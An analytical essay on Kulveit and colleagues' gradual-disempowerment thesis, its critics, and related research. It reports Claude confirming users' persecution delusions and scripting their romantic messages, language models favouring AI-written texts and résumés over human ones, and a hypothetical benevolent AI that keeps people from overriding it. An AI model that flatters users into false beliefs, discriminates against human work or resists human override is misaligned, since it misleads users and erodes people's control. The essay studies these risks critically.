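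Programming probably still belongs in the cyborg period, though coding agents can now write much of the code, leaving people to decide what to build and whether the result is any good. The blog post *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job* argues that human-AI teams still beat AI alone in software engineering, partly because someone has to tell the agent what the company or customer wants. The budget test left open whether telling the agent this counts as part of the work. If it does, programming may never leave the cyborg period, however little code people write.

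Comparing people, AI systems and teams of both on the same tasks would give a better answer. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, propose such an experiment with real software issues, but they have not run it. They also cite an Anthropic estimate that its models augment human work in 52% of the tasks people bring to them, up from 47% in 2025. That figure covers many kinds of work and describes how people use AI, not whether human-AI teams outperform AI alone.

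### Who used the term

The 2023 post has received modest attention under its own name. GreaterWrong lists fourteen links to it, several of them from copies of the same posts. *Building AI Research Fleets* includes it under further reading but does not use its three periods in the argument. Other alignment researchers were already promoting "cyborgism", a way of doing research with AI that keeps people in control, so the word "cyborg" did not originate with Kulveit. He and Hadshar recommended those researchers' work.

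Seb Krier later described a "Cyborg Era" in which people and AI both contribute to many kinds of work. According to *And once they take our jobs*, an essay responding to Krier, he expects it to last about 10 to 20 years. The essay broadly agrees, but predicts that unemployment will rise steadily in the second half of the era, since AI may take over new jobs before people can retrain for them. The idea is very similar to Kulveit's, but the essay does not mention him, and shared vocabulary does not show that either author got it from him. The essay also describes one era for the whole economy, whereas Kulveit and Hadshar wanted to look at each domain separately.

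### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and Hadshar warned that once AI systems are clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course. In January 2025, Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published *Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*. The title refers to a process that could leave people clearly less powerful than AI systems without any of those systems seizing power. Kulveit and Douglas appear to share first authorship, since the author list marks both with an asterisk. A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed in July.

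The argument starts from the claim that states, economies and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. But history includes many terrible exceptions, and nothing guarantees that the alignment will last.

According to the paper, people maintain this alignment in two ways. One is explicit control, as when voters remove a government or customers stop buying a product. The other is implicit alignment, which comes from the systems' need for human labour and thought. A government that lets its population starve also loses taxpayers, officials and soldiers, even if nobody can vote. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. This also makes its importance hard to test.

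"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that both kinds of influence will weaken as AI replaces people. Implicit alignment depends on the systems needing people, so it weakens directly. Explicit control weakens because people without wages have less to spend, and a state that does not need its citizens has less reason to keep their votes meaningful.

AI may also pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. If a company already profits from keeping users on an app longer than they would like, better AI will help it keep them there. Each system can then worsen the others, for instance when companies use their profits to influence the laws that govern them. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes this as an existential catastrophe that could plausibly end in human extinction.

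None of these steps requires an AI that disobeys. An AI system may do exactly what a company wants, and the company may want to replace its staff before a competitor does. "Gradual Disempowerment" therefore argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

### The economy, culture and states

People matter to the economy as both customers and workers. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP in the United States, so most firms have to make things that people want. Labour receives about 60% of income, which gives people much of the money they spend. These figures overlap, so they can't be added, but they show how wages support human demand. Automation could break that connection, as Kulveit had suggested in his 2023 thought experiment about the labour share.

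The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people control 70 of them. If it grows to 10,000 units and people control 200, they are almost three times as rich, but their share has fallen from 70% to 2%. This is relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need, perhaps because automated companies outbid them for land and energy.

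Relative disempowerment does not necessarily lead to absolute disempowerment. Two percent of an enormous economy could feed everybody, so people would starve only if they lost that share too, or if competition made necessities unaffordable. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats this as a real risk because people with little influence would have trouble defending even a small share.

People have always created cultural ideas, chosen which to pass on, and been their audience. This sets some limit on how harmful a culture can become, since an ideology that ruins its followers eventually loses the people who spread it. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss cultural works, and provide companionship. In 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar speculated that most cultural change might one day happen in computers instead of brains, and that different ideas would succeed as a result. The 2025 paper treats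 this as a loss of human influence, because ideas could then spread widely without being good for people.

The paper compares a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, one that lives on income from natural resources. Kulveit had made the same comparison to Filan, and Norway is as much of a counterexample here. But the analogy may understate the danger. Even an oil state needs human officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and a state that automates these jobs would lose that constraint.

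### Whether institutions can check one another

One objection is that people would notice what was happening and use one institution to correct another. If automation destroys wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income.

Suppose people earn 60 of every 100 units of output as wages, and automation reduces this to 10. If the state collects 50 from AI companies and distributes it, people's total income returns to 60, but they now depend on the state for most of it. The state can cut these payments without losing anything it needs to function, whereas an employer who cuts wages too far loses workers. Citizens can still vote against the cut, but they cannot go on strike. The state also depends for its revenue on AI companies, which have the money and a reason to lobby for lower taxes.

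This is a good reply to anyone who thinks redistribution solves the whole problem, but it does not show that redistribution would fail. Pensioners in many countries already depend on the state, and governments are often afraid to cut their pensions. This gives some reason for optimism that voting can protect them. But these governments still need workers who expect to retire one day, so pensions can't show how a state would behave if it needed almost nobody's work.

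"Gradual Disempowerment" makes a similar reply about culture and the state. People might use laws and social norms to protect human jobs, but companies that gain from automation can spend money to change both. The objection is strongest if people act early, while they still have most of the economic power. The paper gives little basis for estimating how long they will keep it.

### Earlier versions of the argument

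The paper credits several earlier writers. Paul Christiano had described a slow failure in which society gets better at pursuing things it can measure, such as profit, and loses the ability to steer toward what people really want. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell had classified risks by who is responsible, including cases where many companies and AI systems cause harm together and nobody in particular is to blame. Scott Alexander had imagined an economy without people.

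Perhaps the closest work is Atoosa Kasirzadeh's, which distinguished a sudden AI catastrophe from an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken society until it may collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques both Kasirzadeh's account and the 2025 paper, treating them as versions of one hypothesis. But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions do not have to collapse, and may become richer and more effective while serving people less. The idea of a slow catastrophe was not new. The 2025 paper mainly added an explanation of how the same loss of human participation could affect the economy, culture and states together.

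### Proposed remedies

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes four kinds of response. The first is to measure the problem, for instance by tracking how much of the economy and of public decision-making still depends on people. The second is to limit AI's influence through human oversight, restrictions on what AI systems may own or decide, or taxes on AI revenue. The third is to strengthen human influence directly, with better democratic processes and AI systems that represent people's interests. The fourth is to research how to align whole societies of people and AI systems, which is close to the theory of hierarchical agency that Kulveit seeks.

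Limits on AI are hard to adopt because a country or company that adopts them alone may lose to one that does not. Measurement is easier to start, but it helps only if somebody acts on the results. "Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

In their 2026 paper on evaluation, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a more specific attempt to change the direction of AI development. They argue that benchmarks usually compare an AI working alone with a human working alone, which encourages developers to replace people. Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson made a similar case on economic grounds in 2025. Kulveit and his colleagues add that testing humans and AIs as teams would also reward helpful qualities in an AI, such as asking good questions or teaching its human partner.

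There is some evidence that the choice of test matters. The paper cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI more accurate on its own can make the human-AI team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. In the proposed software experiment, participants would fix real issues from open-source projects. The researchers would compare people alone, AI alone, teams working together in real time, and teams whose members take turns. They would measure speed, quality, whether people were right to overrule the AI, and whether people's unaided programming improved afterwards.

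Such tests are slow and expensive, so the authors suggest using AI simulations of human partners for early screening. They concede that these simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users, and would still use real participants to test systems close to release.

Better human-AI teams could prolong the cyborg period by making human work more valuable, but they do not remove the incentive to drop the human once AI alone is cheaper. The paper also recommends that researchers publish detailed logs of people and AI working together. These logs would help developers build better AI partners, but records of people correcting an AI's mistakes could also be used to train the next system to work without human help.

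## Who took up gradual disempowerment and who disputes it

Gradual disempowerment has reached a much wider audience than box inversion or cyborg periods. Eisenpress (2024) used the phrase a year before Kulveit's preprint, in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Press coverage of the preprint included The Decoder's *Study warns*, which introduced the idea as a lesser-known existential risk. Kulveit and colleagues then published the argument as an eleven-page position paper in the 2025 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Position papers need not report experiments, so acceptance shows that reviewers found the argument worth discussing but does not show that anyone had tested it.

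In spring 2026, the reference site Longterm Wiki listed 49 citations for the preprint and classed two of them as influential. The count is only a rough guide, because the site does not name the scholarly index it used and indexes differ in what they count.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), released in January 2026, was the first large study of disempowerment in real use of AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written the gradual disempowerment paper, so the study is partly an extension of their own idea. The other two were at Anthropic when the study came out.

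Sharma and colleagues consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about nature, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

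This is quite different from the loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Under the new definition, a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of prison, and so can someone who has lost their job to AI and whose vote no longer matters, as long as they understand their situation and act on their own values. Conversely, a chatbot could flatter a powerful person into a delusion without reducing humanity's influence over the economy.

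Sharma and colleagues connect the two kinds through competition. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If people in these teams let the AI's judgement replace their own, and the teams still win because they are faster, important work could stop reflecting human values while people are still doing it, and disempowerment could begin during the cyborg period.

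A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what they do afterwards, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated each type of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases include an AI confirming a delusion about a government plot and a user handing over decisions in many parts of life.

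More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. On a four-level scale this is a lenient test, because a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that was not severe. The study is therefore better evidence of where the problem is concentrated than of exactly how common it is.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

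The AI rarely made things up. More often, a user suggested a belief, the AI agreed emphatically, and the user built on its answer. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and social media activity as proof that somebody was persecuting the user. In another, it wrote out romantic messages for the user and said how many hours to wait before sending them.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to tell it.

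The researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of rated conversations may have changed. For example, if Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more of the feedback.

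The user ratings matter more for Kulveit's argument. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, but less often when they had already acted against their values. A company that trained its AI only to earn immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse without intending to.

A further experiment found less pressure towards disempowering answers than the ratings suggest. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. A preference model predicts which answers people will like, and developers use it in training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

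### Models that prefer text by models

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a PNAS article Kulveit co-wrote, examines another way people might lose influence. It tested whether language models favour things that other language models describe. The study is related work rather than an example of the gradual disempowerment paper's influence, since an earlier version, *AI AI Bias* (2024), appeared six months before that paper's preprint, and the PNAS article does not use the term "gradual disempowerment".

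The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write alternatives. They then asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to recommend either an item with a human-written description or one with a model-written description. They also asked human research assistants to choose, without telling them who had written what. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the model-written description.

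| Item | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The human choices matter because a model might prefer model-written text simply because it is better. Quality is a poor explanation of the product results, since people mostly preferred the human descriptions. For papers and films, people also liked GPT-4's text, so the only evidence for bias is the gap of 17 or 12 percentage points between model and human choices. With GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was no gap in the expected direction.

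Only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, and they were not real customers. The models are also old, so the result for products, though striking, doesn't show how a model released in 2026 would choose.

Models also tend to choose whichever item they see first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. This balances the tendency but can still hide a preference. Suppose a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of the text. Half of those picks, 40% of the total, will be model-written text. If the model favours model-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, that adds another 18%. The measured preference is then 58%, far below the 90% the model shows when it isn't simply picking the first item.

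Laurito and colleagues describe two possible consequences. If companies use AI mainly as an assistant, people may have to pay for a good model to write their applications and sales pitches, which they call a "gate tax". If AI agents trade independently and outsiders cannot use the best models, the agents may gradually trade mostly with one another. The second resembles the web of automated companies in Kulveit's writing on box inversion. The experiments support the first more directly, because they show a bias against human prose, which people with access to a model can avoid by having it write for them.

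In a comment quoted by Futurism, Kulveit said he expected a similar effect in the evaluation of job applicants, schoolwork and grants. Xu, Li and Jiang studied job applications in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports a self-preference bias of 68% to 88% against human-written résumés, even after controlling for content quality.

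The models in that study also preferred résumés they had written to those written by other models, so part of the effect may be a preference for their own style rather than for AI over people. This would still be unfair to applicants who write their own résumés, but models from different companies would be less likely to favour one another.

### Policy myopia as a cause

Some researchers have since tried to explain more exactly how people would lose control. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment would happen mainly through decision-makers' tendency to concentrate on conspicuous but minor problems, which other researchers treat as a misuse of attention that better management could fix. Once AI systems allocate resources quickly, human deliberation looks like a wasteful delay, and institutions have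 a reason to remove it. People then lose the ability to do the work themselves, which makes it harder for them to object or take control back.

For example, suppose an AI decides a benefit claim in a second and an official takes an hour to review it. Reviewing 1,000 claims would take 1,000 hours, so a manager will be tempted to review only 50. After a few years, the agency may have few officials who can recognise a bad decision.

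This mechanism is plausible, and one could look for it by tracking how much human review each decision receives. It is less clear why it should be the main one. A company may replace its staff because AI is cheaper, even if its managers are paying attention to the right problems.

### Whether institutions serve people now

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the starting point of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, that social systems are now "fairly aligned" with people. It objects that they neither show this nor say how much alignment is enough. It argues that institutions and people's collective ability to understand problems were already declining, so dependence on AI would grow faster and be harder to reverse.

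The essay uses examples from American education, media and government. The share of adults in the lowest literacy levels grew from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. In 1987, the government repealed the Fairness Doctrine, which had aimed to give audiences proper access to information on matters of public interest. The essay also cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's study of 1,779 policy issues between 1981 and 2002, which found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

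Gilens and Page's finding is the most relevant because it is about whether citizens control the state. If voting protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, more of that protection must come from institutions' need for people's work, and automation would be more dangerous. But a majority could lose most disputes over policy and still receive schools, roads and clean water from the government. Low literacy is weaker evidence because it may make people worse at controlling institutions but doesn't show whom those institutions serve.

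The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears, because Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not claim existing systems are just or fully satisfy human preferences. Their argument requires only that these systems be aligned enough for the loss of that alignment to matter. The essay's objection is more serious for anyone who wants to measure disempowerment, because they would need to know how much influence people had before AI arrived.

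Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, raises a similar doubt but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It calls the paper "one of the smarter arguments" but asks when humans were ever in control. It notes that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit anyone except extreme criminals. The post predicts that AI ownership will be widespread because people can copy models cheaply, and argues that AIs in China and America are unlikely to collude against humanity.

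The comparison with a lone individual is limited because that person lives under laws and customs that also protect millions of others, most of whom employers and governments need. That person's safety today does not show what would happen if nearly everyone became unnecessary at once.

The point about collusion also applies mostly to a different scenario. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, firms replace people to compete with one another, so rivalry between AI systems could make the problem worse. Widespread ownership is a better reason for optimism. It could give people an income and a legal right to direct their AI systems, though owners might still hand over most decisions if that made them more money.

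### Conflict and resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that scenarios of gradual catastrophe leave out how societies respond to technology. In these scenarios, every feedback loop makes the danger worse, as when companies spend their profits from automation on lobbying. But lost jobs could anger voters, who might then elect a government that restricts automation. Jedlička thinks that Kulveit's group and Atoosa Kasirzadeh both describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition.

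People may also act before the technology changes their lives. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they will withdraw their money and cause it to fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs could strike or vote for restrictions while employers still need them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change caused by the expectation of powerful AI.

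In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues discuss how people might use one institution to correct another, but expect AI to weaken these corrections. It therefore goes too far to say that the paper considers only reinforcing feedback. Jedlička has a stronger case in asking for more detail about who would resist and how much difference they could make. Without that detail, it is hard to judge whether people would act before losing too much power.

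Conflict could also speed up automation. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a forum post about the paper, warned against rallying the United States for a life-or-death struggle with China, because that spirit seems easier to rouse than to control. Citizens who might otherwise oppose automation could accept it to help their country win. Jedlička's argument gives reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it does not show that the alternatives would leave people with more power.

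Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a similar outcome could arise without competition, because a single AI that treats its benevolent goal as settled could look after people while making sure they never use their power to override it. If so, reducing competition between companies and states would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

### Advocacy, arms control and the press

David Duvenaud has promoted a particularly pessimistic version of the idea. In an August 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice about global problems, he put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, where doom means the destruction of much of what humanity values. This number is his personal judgement and does not follow from the argument in the 2025 paper.

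Some forum authors now use gradual disempowerment as a starting point. *Human empowerment in an AI society* calls it one of the central failure modes of advanced AI, credits all six of the paper's authors, and then discusses how people might keep their influence.

The idea has also entered the debate on arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adopts three of Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities: distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, finding the thresholds beyond which people have lost too much influence, and measuring which remedies work. The paper adds that even within military AI, the concept still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. It suggests looking for gradual changes in long-term data and making better use of the kinds of judgement at which people still outperform AI.

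Counting human decisions would not be enough to measure disempowerment. If an officer approves all 100 targets an AI recommends, the officer has formally made 100 decisions, but the result might have been the same without them. The officer may also have checked each recommendation carefully and found it correct. An inspector could tell these cases apart by slipping in some bad recommendations and seeing whether the officer rejects them. Arms-control negotiators would need a test like this before they could write a limit on disempowerment into an agreement.

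In October 2026, nearly two years after the preprint, CBS News brought the idea to a general audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. In the article's summary, researchers say the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now, and one calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The reporter, Shaun Raviv, had a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports news coverage of AI, so the article may partly reflect outside funding for the subject.
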